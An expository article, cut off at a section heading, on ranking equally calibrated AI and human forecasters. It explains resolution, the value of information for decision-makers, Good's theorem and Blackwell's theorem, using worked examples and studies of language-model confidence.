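# Ranking equally calibrated AI advisors by how informative they are

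## What calibration leaves open

A probability forecast is a numerical estimate of how likely something is, such as a 30% chance of rain or a 90% chance that a diagnosis is right. An advisor is any person or AI system that gives such forecasts. The usual first check on an advisor is whether it is calibrated, meaning that for every probability p it forecasts, the event happens in a share p of the cases given that forecast. For example, if an advisor is calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days to which it gives a 30% chance of rain.

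Users can take a calibrated advisor's numbers at face value, but calibration is a weak standard. An advisor with no information beyond the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event happens, can stay calibrated by reporting that rate every time. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) gives an example in which rain falls on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster announces 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another announces 50% every day. Both are calibrated (the second is slightly off after each odd day, when there has been one more wet day than dry, but the gap shrinks toward zero over time), yet the first is clearly more useful for planning.

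### An event in the world, or the advisor's own answer

AI systems give two kinds of probabilities, one of which concerns events in the world. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six language models for the probability of a yes on each of 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events. The models were given only the question and could not search the web. The market had already settled every question, so the researchers could check the forecasts against what happened.

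Other probabilities concern the advisor's own answer. If a model answers a trivia question and attaches 80% to its answer, the event is that the answer is right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) distinguished the probability that a particular answer is correct from the probability that the model knows the answer, which they trained models to estimate from the question alone.

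The definition of calibration stays the same, but the base rate is now the model's overall accuracy. A model that gets 80% of its answers right and gives 80% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated. However, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such a model gives its right and wrong answers identical scores.

Comparisons between calibrated advisors are clearest when both forecast the same events, because they then face the same base rate. Two models that judge their own answers usually have different base rates, because one gets more answers right. A user may sensibly prefer the more accurate model even if its confidence numbers are less informative.

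### Four advisors with the same calibration

Suppose, then, that an event happens in half of all cases, and that four advisors forecast it.

| Advisor | Forecasts, and the share of cases that get each | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% in every case | 0 |
| Coarse | 30% in half, 70% in half | 0.04 |
| Fine | 10% in a quarter, 50% in half, 90% in a quarter | 0.08 |
| Specialist | 0% in a tenth, 50% in eight tenths, 100% in a tenth | 0.05 |

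All four are perfectly calibrated, which is easiest to see by counting. Over 1,000 cases the fine advisor gives 10% to 250 of them, and the event happens in 25. It gives 50% to another 500, and the event happens in 250. It gives 90% to the last 250, and the event happens in 225. Each forecast matches the record of its own group, and the total, 25 + 250 + 225, comes to 500 events in 1,000 cases, which is the base rate again. (These are long-run figures. In an actual batch of 250 cases at 10%, the count would usually land within ten or so of 25.)

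When the fine advisor gives a case a 90% probability, the constant advisor gives it 50%, and neither is wrong. Calibration is a property of an advisor's whole record, so a single forecast cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated.

Researchers usually display calibration on a chart. The horizontal axis shows the forecast, and the vertical axis shows how often the event happened in cases with that forecast. A calibrated advisor's points all lie on the diagonal. The constant advisor has one point, in the middle. The coarse advisor has two, the fine advisor has three, and the specialist has one in the middle and one at each end of the diagonal. Since all these points are on the diagonal, the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is zero for all four advisors.

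The plain chart shows that some advisors' points spread further along the diagonal than others', but not how many cases each point represents. An advisor that gave 10% in one of every hundred cases, 90% in another and 50% in the rest would produce the same three points as the fine advisor, but would be barely distinguishable from the constant one.

Resolution is the quantity that separates them. It measures how far the outcome rates attached to an advisor's different forecasts spread around the base rate. For each forecast p the advisor uses, take the share of cases w(p) that get it and the rate r(p) at which the event happens in those cases. With b for the base rate,

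resolution = sum over all p of w(p) × (r(p) − b)².

If the advisor is calibrated, r(p) = p, and resolution is the variance of the forecasts. The coarse advisor's forecasts both lie 0.2 from the base rate, so its resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. The fine advisor's resolution is 0.25 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0² + 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.08. The specialist's forecasts of 0 and 1 lie 0.5 from the base rate, but each is made only 10% of the time, so its resolution is 2 × 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.05. The constant advisor always forecasts the base rate, so its resolution is 0. The near-constant advisor with the fine advisor's chart has a resolution of 0.0032, one twenty-fifth of the fine advisor's.

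*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether pictured cells belonged to one particular type. It explains that with a base rate of 50%, resolution cannot exceed 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A judge reaches this maximum by never giving the same probability to a cell of that type and a cell of another type. A judge who was certain and wrong about every cell would also reach it, because they would have separated the two groups perfectly but given them the wrong probabilities.

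Foster and Hart describe forecasting as two jobs, sorting cases into bins and labelling each bin with a probability. Calibration measures how accurate the labels are, while resolution measures how well the cases are sorted. In their example, where wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who announces a 75% chance of rain on the wet days and 25% on the dry ones has sorted the days perfectly, but the labels should be 100% and 0%.

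Miscalibration is a less serious fault than failing to distinguish between cases, because a user with a long enough record can correct it. If it has rained on 20% of the days that a forecaster put at 30%, the user can read 30% as 20%. Relabelling can't help with an advisor that gives every case the same probability, because all the cases stay in one bin. Calibration and the ability to distinguish between cases can also improve separately. When Kadavath and colleagues put more worked examples into the prompt before asking models to judge their own answers, calibration improved more than the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

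### Weather forecasters, perfect and useless

The distinction grew out of weather forecasting. American forecasters were already giving the public a daily percentage chance of rain, which produced long records of probabilities with a clear outcome for each. Other professions mostly lack such records. Studies in the 1970s found that experienced forecasters were well calibrated on the whole.

A. P. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) set out the standard account. It defined calibration by a forecaster's long-run record and plotted the calibration curve against the diagonal. Dawid noted that a forecaster who always gave the long-term frequency of rain would be well calibrated. Calibration was therefore not enough to make forecasts good, though many considered it a minimum requirement. He also saw an advantage in the definition, which needs only forecasts and outcomes and not a "true"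 probability of rain for a given day, a notion he doubted anyone could define precisely.

Dawid's main result was that a forecaster must be certain of his own long-run calibration if his probabilities obey the laws of probability and he learns each day's weather before forecasting the next. He must be certain that his average forecast will match the share of wet days as the number of days checked grows without end, even if the days are selected by a rule, provided the rule uses only what he knew beforehand. Dawid found this troubling because no realistic forecaster has such faith in his own calibration, and he concluded that internal consistency could not be the whole of rational belief.

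For comparing advisors, the freedom to choose which days to check matters more than the paradox, as Dawid's own example shows. A forecaster assumes that each day's rain is independent of the day before, and after r wet days out of n, gives rain a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2). If the frequency of rain settles down, so do the forecasts, and the forecaster becomes a constant advisor that passes the ordinary calibration check in nearly any climate. But if wet days tend to follow wet days, an evaluator who checks only the days after rain will find a larger share of wet days than the advisor forecast. The advisor is miscalibrated on those days, even though it is calibrated over all days. To think of checking them, however, the evaluator needs the idea that yesterday's rain matters, which the advisor lacked.

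DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, developed Dawid's passing remark into a theory. They described a forecaster by two functions: how often each forecast x occurs, and how often it rains when the forecast is x. Calibration fixes the second function, because the rate of rain at x must be x, so two calibrated forecasters can differ only in the first, the distribution of their forecasts. This distribution must average to the base rate, and any distribution with that average could be the record of some calibrated forecaster. Comparing calibrated forecasters is therefore equivalent to comparing distributions with the same average.

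Well calibrated forecasters range from one who gives the base rate every day, and is "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows that rate, to one who only ever announces 0% or 100% and is always right. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, called these the useless forecaster and the perfect forecaster, and applied the scheme to the expert systems of the time as well as to people. His intuition was that, among calibrated experts, the best are those whose forecasts you can least predict before you ask, since there is little point in asking if you know that the answer will be close to 50%.

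### Choosing among equals

The useless forecaster is still a concern. Li and colleagues compared each language model with one that always forecasts the base rate, scoring both by the average squared distance between forecast and outcome. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, the four Claude models beat the constant forecast by a small margin, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was indistinguishable from it, and a smaller Qwen model did worse. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no access to search, so the result doesn't show how well the best AI forecasters can now do. In July 2026 the team that runs the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench reported that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, where superforecasters are an elite group of human forecasters. Still, the comparison shows that probabilities that look respectable can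 be little or no better than a constant forecast.

Models' confidence in their own answers is a closer match for the four advisors. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared several ways of extracting confidence from small Qwen models, using 842 questions of which the models got 28% right. Two of the signals were the confidence the model stated and how much ten separately sampled answers to the same question agreed. Stated confidence had the lower calibration error, 0.037 against 0.070, but its resolution was 0.032, half the agreement signal's 0.064. With a base rate of 28%, resolution can be at most about 0.20, so stated confidence reached roughly 16% of the maximum and agreement roughly 31%. That gap is almost exactly the one between the coarse advisor and the fine one, and choosing the signal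 with the lower calibration error would have meant choosing the less informative one.

The calibration chart can fail to reveal this. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked a small model to identify dishes in photographs and plotted both the confidence it stated as a number and the average probability it had assigned to the words of its answer. On clear photographs, both signals were near the diagonal and looked alike. The chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.49 for stated confidence, no better than a coin toss, and 0.92 for the word probabilities. Those two figures are weak evidence because they rest on a single mistake in 100 photographs. On badly blurred photographs, where the model made seven mistakes, the gap was similar, with 0.57 for stated confidence and 0.96 for the word probabilities.

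Which of several equally calibrated advisors is best depends on the user. The fine advisor has the highest resolution of the four, but only the specialist ever removes all doubt, and someone who acts only when certain can do nothing with the fine advisor's 90%. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) poses the same problem for predictors in general and finds a partial answer in the Blackwell order, which ranks one source above another only if every user does at least as well with it. Real advisors are also harder to compare than those in the example. The example stipulates the four advisors' shares and outcome rates, whereas someone choosing a real advisor has a limited record to go on, and the advisor may have an interest in passing the test.

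## What a forecast is worth to someone who must act

The value of a forecast depends on what its user can do about the event. Suppose a concert organiser must choose between an open-air concert, a tent and an indoor venue without knowing whether it will rain. It rains on half of all concert days. The table shows the profits in thousands of dollars, where p is the chance of rain.

| Action | Profit if dry | Profit if it rains | Expected profit | Best when p is |
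|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open air | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10p | below 1/3 |
| Tent | 7 | 6 | 7 − p | between 1/3 and 0.6 |
| Indoors | 4 | 8 | 4 + 4p | above 0.6 |

In general, write u(a, 1) for the payoff of action a if the event happens and u(a, 0) for its payoff if the event does not. A user who trusts the forecast p and takes the best action for it expects

V(p) = max over actions a of [p × u(a, 1) + (1 − p) × u(a, 0)].

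For each action, the expression in brackets is a straight line in p, and the value function V is the highest of these lines at each p. In the example, V falls along the open-air line from 10 to about 6.7, then along the tent line to 6.4, and then rises along the indoor line to 8. A curve built this way is always convex, meaning that a line segment joining two points on the curve never passes below it.

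Convexity is the reason a calibrated forecast cannot lower the user's expected payoff. With only the base rate of 50% to go on, the organiser hires the tent and expects 6.5. Now suppose the coarse advisor from the previous section forecasts 30% on half the days and 70% on the other half. The organiser goes ahead in the open air on the 30% days, expecting 7, and moves indoors on the 70% days, expecting 6.8. The average is 6.9. The two forecasts still average 50%, but 6.9 is the midpoint of a line joining two points on V, and that line lies above the curve. Jensen's inequality is the general rule: for any convex V,

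E[V(p)] ≥ V(E[p]).

A calibrated advisor's forecasts average to the base rate, so the right-hand side is the user's expected payoff without the advisor. The difference between the two sides is the value of information, which is how much the advice raises that payoff. For this organiser, the coarse advisor is worth 0.4, or $400 a concert. The fine advisor is worth $900 and the specialist $500.

Calibration also ensures that the organiser earns, on average, the profit given by V. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* shows that a calibrated advisor's payoff is the average of V over its forecasts, whereas with a miscalibrated advisor the user acts on the forecast but earns a payoff that depends on the true rate. If an advisor knew nothing and announced 10% or 90% at random, the organiser would hold half the concerts in the open air, for an average profit of 5, and half indoors,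 for 6. The overall average of 5.5 is $1,000 a concert worse than hiring the tent every time. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves more generally that if an advisor is perfectly calibrated, no rule for turning its forecasts into actions does better than taking them at face value, whatever the decision, and that only calibrated advisors have this property.

### Good's theorem on free evidence

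The statistician I. J. Good published a more general version of the argument in a three-page note in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about betting on a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and everything else the bettor knows. On the view of probability that Ayer was attacking, each number is correct relative to its own evidence, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to base a bet on the second.

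Good's answer was that the better-informed choice has at least as high an expected payoff. Suppose an observation could have several results E₁, E₂ and so on, and write EU(a | Eₖ) for the expected payoff of action a given result Eₖ. The two options are then worth

- acting now: max over a of Σₖ P(Eₖ) × EU(a | Eₖ)
- looking first: Σₖ P(Eₖ) × max over a of EU(a | Eₖ)

Someone who looks at the result before acting can choose a different action for each possible result, instead of one action to cover them all. The maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima, so looking first is at least as good as acting now. It is strictly better unless a single action would be best after every possible result.

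The theorem has three main conditions: the evidence costs nothing, the user updates by Bayes' rule, and the user then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Time and attention count as costs, so the theorem does not cover someone who has to work to absorb the advice. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that the theorem also assumes that the user is certain beforehand of updating and choosing properly, and that looking at the evidence does not change the situation. His example of the second assumption failing is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up.

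Other exceptions are harder to dismiss. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a psychologist who predicts which of two boxes you would choose if you had no evidence, and puts $1 in that box. Someone who saw where the money went offers you a note naming the box, and you are 90% confident that the note is correct. You can expect to get the dollar if you ignore the note, but only 90 cents on average if you read it, because you will then follow it. Good's formula goes wrong here because it computes the value of an uninformed choice from fixed probabilities for the two boxes, although the money's location depends on the psychologist's prediction of that choice. Ordinary forecasts of rain or disease don't raise this problem, because neither rain nor disease depends on a prediction of what the forecast's users would have done without it.

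Skyrms also shows that the theorem assumes very little about the evidence itself. It is enough that you expect your future self to be calibrated, meaning that if you suppose your later probability for an event will be 70%, you now give the event a 70% chance, and likewise for every other value. A user who trusts an advisor's calibration and intends to adopt its forecasts is in the same position.

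That trust may be misplaced, and Good's theorem concerns only what the user expects given their own probabilities. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson separated expected gains from actual gains in a 1931 paper, which Torsell rediscovered as a forerunner of Good's. One of her arguments, like Good's, concerns the gains a bettor expects given the bettor's own probabilities. In the other, she assumes that those probabilities match the actual frequencies of the events, and concludes that the better-informed bettor will win at least as much over a series of bets. Calibrated probabilities satisfy this assumption, which users can test against a record of forecasts and outcomes.

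### The threshold decision

Many decisions come down to acting or not acting. *Decision curve analysis revisited* works through the case of a doctor deciding whether to treat. Let P be the profit from treating a patient who has the disease, and L the loss from treating one who does not. Treatment is worthwhile if p × P exceeds (1 − p) × L, which means that p must exceed

t = L / (L + P).

A doctor who thinks the benefit of a correct treatment is four times the harm of a needless one has a decision threshold of 20%, and should treat whenever the probability of disease is above it.

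Dividing every payoff by L + P puts all such decisions on one scale. The payoff from acting is then y − t, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the payoff from not acting is 0. At a forecast of p, acting has an expected payoff of p − t, and the user acts only if this is positive. A calibrated advisor therefore gives its user an average payoff of E[(p − t)⁺], where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero.

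To find the value of the advice, subtract what the user would get from the base rate alone. If the base rate is 50% and t is no more than 0.5, a user without advice might as well act every time, for an average payoff of 0.5 − t. That is also the average of p − t over all the advisor's forecasts. The advice lets the user stay out of the cases where p is below t, saving t − p in each. The gain is therefore

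E[(p − t)⁺] − (0.5 − t) = E[(t − p)⁺].

The right-hand side, plotted against t, is the advisor's integrated distribution curve, which gives the average amount by which its forecasts fall below t. If t is above 0.5, a user without advice never acts, so the gain is E[(p − t)⁺]. The example advisors all spread their forecasts symmetrically around 50%, so each is worth as much at a threshold of 0.8 as at 0.2.

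| Advisor | Gain at t = 0.5 | Gain at t = 0.2 | Gain at t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Specialist | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Perfect | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.5, a user without advice breaks even whether they act or not. Over 1,000 cases, the coarse advisor gives 500 a 30% chance, and not acting on those avoids an average loss of 0.2 per case, or 100 in total. The fine advisor gives only 250 cases a 10% chance, but not acting on those avoids an average loss of 0.4 per case, also 100 in total. The two advisors are therefore worth the same to this user, although the fine one has twice the resolution. The specialist avoids a loss of 0.5 per case in only 100 cases, or 50 in total.

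When acting costs 0.2, the coarse advisor becomes worthless because it never changes what the user does. Its forecasts are still accurate and still differ from case to case, but the lowest is 30%, so the user acts every time, as they would have without it. The fine advisor's 10% forecasts do change the user's action. The event happens in 25 of those 250 cases, so acting on all of them would bring in 25 and cost 250 × 0.2 = 50. Its 90% forecasts add nothing, because the user would have acted in those cases anyway.

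At a threshold of 0.1, acting in the same 250 cases would bring in 25 and cost 25, so the user is indifferent and the fine advisor provides no gain either. Only the specialist saves the user anything, because it rules the event out in 100 cases. The specialist provides a fifth of the perfect advisor's gain at every threshold, because it is certain of the outcome in a fifth of cases and gives only the base rate in the rest.

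The concert organiser has three actions and so faces two of these threshold decisions. One is whether to give up the open air, at a forecast of 1/3, and the other is whether to go indoors, at 0.6. The slope of V jumps by 9 at the first threshold and by 5 at the second. An advisor's value to the organiser is its gain at each threshold times the size of the jump there, added over the two thresholds. For the coarse advisor this is 9 × 0.0167 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.4, as before. Any decision about a yes-or-no event can be split into threshold decisions in this way, so an advisor that gains at least as much as another at every threshold is at least as good for every user.

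### Thresholds in medicine and weather

Medical researchers have made this kind of comparison since 2006 using decision curve analysis, which plots a model's net benefit against the threshold, alongside the results of treating everyone and treating no one. Net benefit is the share of patients treated correctly minus t/(1 − t) times the share treated needlessly. It equals the threshold payoff above divided by 1 − t, so it ranks models in the same order at any given threshold. *Decision curve analysis* gives the example of two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One was better at telling patients apart, with an AUROC (the chance that a man with cancer gets a higher forecast than a man without) of 0.67 against 0.61, but it was somewhat miscalibrated. Net benefit at a doctor's own threshold combines this advantage and this flaw into a single figure.

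Weather services have long known that some users get nothing from a given forecast. If someone can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L, their probability threshold for acting is C/L, the cost-loss ratio. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, a page from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, describes users whose ratio kept them from benefiting from a single run of a weather model, even after its output was converted to probabilities.

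The ranking of two forecasts can also change with the user. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compares the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts for 2021 with those of a machine-learning model. The two had similar overall scores for temperature. In a simulated decision about whether to protect crops from frost, the machine-learning model did better for plants that die only in severe cold, but its advantage shrank or reversed for plants that die at milder temperatures. This comparison was based mainly on how closely the costs each forecast implied matched the costs that followed, though the costs themselves showed a similar trend. The evidence is weaker than the table's because neither model was perfectly calibrated and the researchers checked the two against different records of the actual weather.

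### What to pay for advice

Multiplying a gain in the table by the dollar value of one unit gives the most a user should pay for that advisor. Suppose a fruit grower loses $10,000 if frost strikes an unprotected crop, so one unit is $10,000, and half the nights in the season bring frost. Protection costs $2,000 a night and always works, so the threshold is 0.2. The grower should pay at most $250 a night for the fine advisor, $200 for the specialist and nothing for the coarse one. If protection cost $1,000, the fine advisor would be worth nothing and the specialist $100. If it cost $5,000, the coarse and fine advisors would each be worth up to $1,000, and the specialist $500.

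No one should pay more for advice about an event than they would expect to gain from a perfect advisor. *Value of Information* (van Dorp and Mazzuchi, 2006) gives a textbook example about the Dow Jones index. The best choice without advice has an expected value of $580, and consulting a clairvoyant raises this to $1,000, so no expert's advice on the question is worth more than $420.

For rare events, the limit depends heavily on the base rate. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a freeze that occurs one day in 30, causes a loss of 1 if nobody has prepared, and costs 0.1 to guard against. Over 30 days, guarding every day costs 3 and never guarding costs 1 on average, so a sensible user without forecasts does nothing. Perfect forecasts would reduce the average cost to 0.1, so no forecaster can save this user more than 0.9 a month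 on average. A warning is worth heeding only if the chance of a freeze after it exceeds 10%, three times the base rate.

All these prices assume that the user makes the best possible use of the advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a signal in the same way, and notes that it can't be negative because the user can ignore the signal. The paper treats this value as an upper bound on what real users gain, since they may misread the advice or give it the wrong weight.

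The prices also apply only to users who care solely about average profit. As *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains, expected monetary benefit is the usual measure for risk-neutral people. For others, one alternative is the buying price, the most they should pay given their attitude to risk, which can differ from the average gain. Attitude to risk can also change the best threshold. In Stephenson's example, a user who wants the lowest average loss should accept false alarms on about 8% of the days without a freeze, while one who mainly wants to avoid a disastrous month should accept them on about 23%.

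## Blackwell's theorem and the refinement order

At all three thresholds in the previous section's table, the fine advisor was worth at least as much as the coarse one. The coarse advisor might have been worth more at other thresholds. Around 1950 the statistician David Blackwell found a way to make such comparisons for all decisions at once. One source of information is at least as good as another for every possible user exactly when someone could imitate the second by adding noise to the first.

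### Experiments and noise

Blackwell called a source of information an experiment. An experiment is a table with a row for each state of the world and a column for each signal, and each entry is the probability of that signal in that state. For a yes-or-no event there are two states, and an advisor's signals are its forecasts. In every 1,000 cases, the event happens in 500, and the fine advisor forecasts 90% in 225 of those, so the probability of a 90% forecast given that the event happens is 225/500 = 0.45. The other entries are calculated the same way.

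| | Fine: 10% | Fine: 50% | Fine: 90% | Coarse: 30% | Coarse: 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Event does not happen | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Suppose an assistant receives the fine advisor's forecasts and passes on only "30%" or "70%". It turns every 10% into 30% and every 90% into 70%, and tosses a coin when the forecast is 50%. These rules form a noise matrix M whose rows each add up to 1.

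| Forecast received | Chance of passing on 30% | Chance of passing on 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the fine advisor's table by M gives the table for the assistant's messages. When the event happens, the assistant passes on 30% with probability 0.05 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.30. When it does not, the probability is 0.45 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.70. These match the coarse advisor's probabilities, so if P is the fine advisor's table and Q the coarse one's, then Q = PM, and Q is a garbling of P. The noise depends only on the forecast received, so the assistant does not need to know whether the event will happen.

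### The theorem

For any two experiments P and Q about the same states, these statements are equivalent:

1. Q is a garbling of P, so that Q = PM for some noise matrix M.
2. Every user, whatever the payoffs, expects at least as much from the best use of P as from the best use of Q.
3. P's posteriors are a mean-preserving spread of Q's.

A posterior is the probability a user should hold after seeing a signal. A mean-preserving spread of Q's posteriors splits each one into several values that average to the original.

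The full theorem took a few years to prove. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took the idea of ranking experiments by what users can achieve from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He proved that a garbling is never better for any user, but could prove the converse only for two states. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many signals, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without this restriction. Sherman had pointed out that a book on inequalities by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya already contained much of the two-state case in a different form.

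A garbling can't be better than the original, because someone who has P can garble each signal with M and then act as a user of Q would. The garbled signal has the same probabilities as Q in every state, so the expected payoff is the same. The best use of P is therefore at least as good as the best use of Q.

The posteriors lead to the same conclusion. When the assistant passes on 30%, the original forecast was 10% half the time and 50% half the time, so the user's posterior is the average of the two. Garbling therefore pulls posteriors together. A user's value function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the user cannot gain from garbling.

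The converse is harder, because it has to produce a noise matrix from nothing more than the fact that no user prefers Q. The usual proof supposes that no such matrix exists and then constructs a user who does prefer Q. Consider the set of all tables PM that noise can make out of P. A mixture of two noise matrices is another noise matrix, so the set is convex, and it is also closed and bounded. Q lies outside it. A flat boundary must then separate Q from the set, just as one can always draw a straight line between a disc and a point outside it. In algebra, there are numbers u(i, k), one for each state i and each signal k of Q, such that

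Σ Q(i, k) × u(i, k) > Σ (PM)(i, k) × u(i, k) for every noise matrix M,

where both sums run over all states and signals.

These numbers can be read as payoffs for a user who has one action for each signal of Q, where action k has payoff u(i, k) in state i and all states are equally likely. If the user sees Q and takes action k after signal k, the expected payoff is the left-hand side divided by the number of states. If the user sees P instead, they need a rule for turning its signals into actions, and every such rule, random or not, is a noise matrix. The right-hand side therefore covers every rule the user could follow with P, and it is always smaller than the left-hand side. The user therefore prefers Q to P, so if no user prefers Q, Q must be a garbling of P.

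In *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, Börgers (2023) proves the same step with a two-player game. One player picks a decision rule that makes P look as bad as possible next to Q, and the other picks a way of garbling P. It is easy to show that P can match Q against any single decision rule, using a garbling chosen for that rule. The game's equilibrium gives one garbling that works against every rule.

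The order also applies when the user has no decision to make and cares only about having accurate beliefs. For this case, Pruss (2025) asks when one experiment is at least as good as another by every reasonable measure of accuracy. The test is again a comparison of averages of convex functions of the posteriors, which he traces to Blackwell's 1953 paper.

### Calibrated forecasts as posteriors

In most experiments the signal is only a label, such as a reading on a dial, and the user has to work out the posterior from it. A calibrated advisor's forecast is already the posterior, because the event happens in, for example, 30% of the cases forecast at 30%. Blackwell also used posteriors as signals in his proofs. He replaced each signal with the posterior it would produce if all states had been equally likely beforehand, and showed that users lose nothing as a result.

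DeGroot and Fienberg built their theory of forecasters on this connection. Let v_A(x) be the share of cases in which forecaster A announces x. A is at least as refined as B if there are noise probabilities h(y | x), the chance of replacing x by y, such that for every y

Σ h(y | x) × v_A(x) = v_B(y) and Σ h(y | x) × x × v_A(x) = y × v_B(y),

where the sums run over A's forecasts x. The first equation makes each garbled forecast as common as it is in B's record. The second keeps the garbled forecasts calibrated, by ensuring that the right number of events falls among the cases relabelled y. For calibrated forecasters, DeGroot and Fienberg showed, refinement and the Blackwell order are the same thing.

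The coarse and fine advisors show how refinement works in both directions. The coarse advisor puts 500 of 1,000 cases at 30%, and these contain 150 events. Suppose a further clue splits them into 250 cases with 25 events and 250 with 125, so that the forecasts can become 10% and 50%. If the same clue splits the 500 cases at 70% into 250 with 125 events and 250 with 225, those forecasts can become 50% and 90%. The result is the fine advisor's record, with 250 cases at 10%, 500 at 50% and 250 at 90%. Merging a random half of the 50% cases with the 10% cases reverses the first split, giving 500 cases with 25 + 125 = 150 events, or 30% again.

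Coin flips are enough to turn a sharper advisor's forecasts into the coarse advisor's, but not to do the reverse. If a coin had split the coarse advisor's 30% cases in two, each half would have contained about 75 events and still deserved a forecast of 30%. Sharper forecasts require information related to the outcome.

The ranking also holds when the base rate changes. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2014) shows that if P is at least as good as Q for every user at one base rate that gives every state some chance, the same is true at all base rates, as long as the entries in the tables stay the same. The calibrated forecasts do have to change. If the event happened in only 10% of cases, the fine advisor would still be better for everybody, but its signals that used to mean 90%, 50% and 10% would mean 50%, 10% and about 1.2%. The coarse advisor's two signals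 would mean about 21% and 4.5%.

### A test for yes-or-no events

For yes-or-no events, we can compare advisors' refinement without the awkward search for a noise matrix. An advisor's integrated distribution curve is C(t) = E[(t − p)⁺]. One calibrated advisor is at least as refined as another with the same base rate if and only if its curve is nowhere lower. This follows from the previous section, because every yes-or-no decision splits into threshold decisions, and the difference between two advisors' gains at a threshold is the difference between their curves there.

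The curves are straight lines between forecasts, so we only need to compare them at the forecasts that either advisor uses. DeGroot and Fienberg give the test as a finite list of sums to check.

| Advisor | C(0.1) | C(0.3) | C(0.5) | C(0.7) | C(0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Coarse | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Fine | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Specialist | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
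| Perfect | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The fine advisor's curve is higher than the coarse advisor's at 0.3 and 0.7 and equal to it in the other three columns. The fine advisor is therefore at least as good for every user, and strictly better for anyone whose threshold is between 0.1 and 0.9 but not exactly 0.5.

Blackwell's 1951 proof of the two-state case also shows how to find the splits. We draw a tangent to the higher curve and call the two points where it cuts the lower curve a and b. We then move the less refined advisor's forecasts that lie between a and b to those two points, keeping their average fixed. This lifts the lower curve to the tangent, and repeating the step brings it as close as desired to the higher curve. For the coarse and fine advisors, two steps are enough. The first tangent runs from 0.1 to 0.5 and splits the 30% forecasts, and the second runs from 0.5 to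 0.9 and splits the 70% forecasts.

If each advisor uses only two forecasts, no curve is needed. Blackwell showed that one advisor dominates if its low forecast is at least as low as the other's and its high forecast is at least as high. An advisor that forecasts only 20% or 80% is therefore better for everyone than the coarse advisor, but one that forecasts only 20% or 60% can't be ranked against it. Blackwell applied this rule to planning a survey. In an example where 10% of a population has a disease and 30% carries a gene, researchers want to know whether the two traits are independent or overlap by some other known amount. They can sample people with the disease, people without it, carriers or non-carriers, and check each person for the other trait. The most informative plan is to sample the rarest of the four groups, which is the people with the disease, whatever decision depends on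 the answer.

DeGroot and Fienberg give another shortcut. A calibrated advisor dominates if it makes each forecast strictly between 0% and 100% no more often than its rival does. The specialist passes this test against the constant advisor because it says 50% in 80% of cases instead of all of them. DeGroot and Fienberg also report a result of Vardeman and Meeden (1983), who looked at wet and dry days separately. If two forecasters are calibrated and one's forecasts on wet days exceed any given level at least as often as the other's, that forecaster is the more refined. Lower forecasts on dry days, in the same sense, are also sufficient. This test is useful when the record is better for one kind of day than the other, but it misses many cases. The fine advisor fails it even against the constant advisor, because it sometimes says 10% when the event happens, while the constant advisor always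 says 50%.

Vardeman and Meeden's result also holds without full calibration, provided that one advisor does better on both wet and dry days and the event never becomes less frequent as either advisor's forecast rises.

### The same test on a ROC curve

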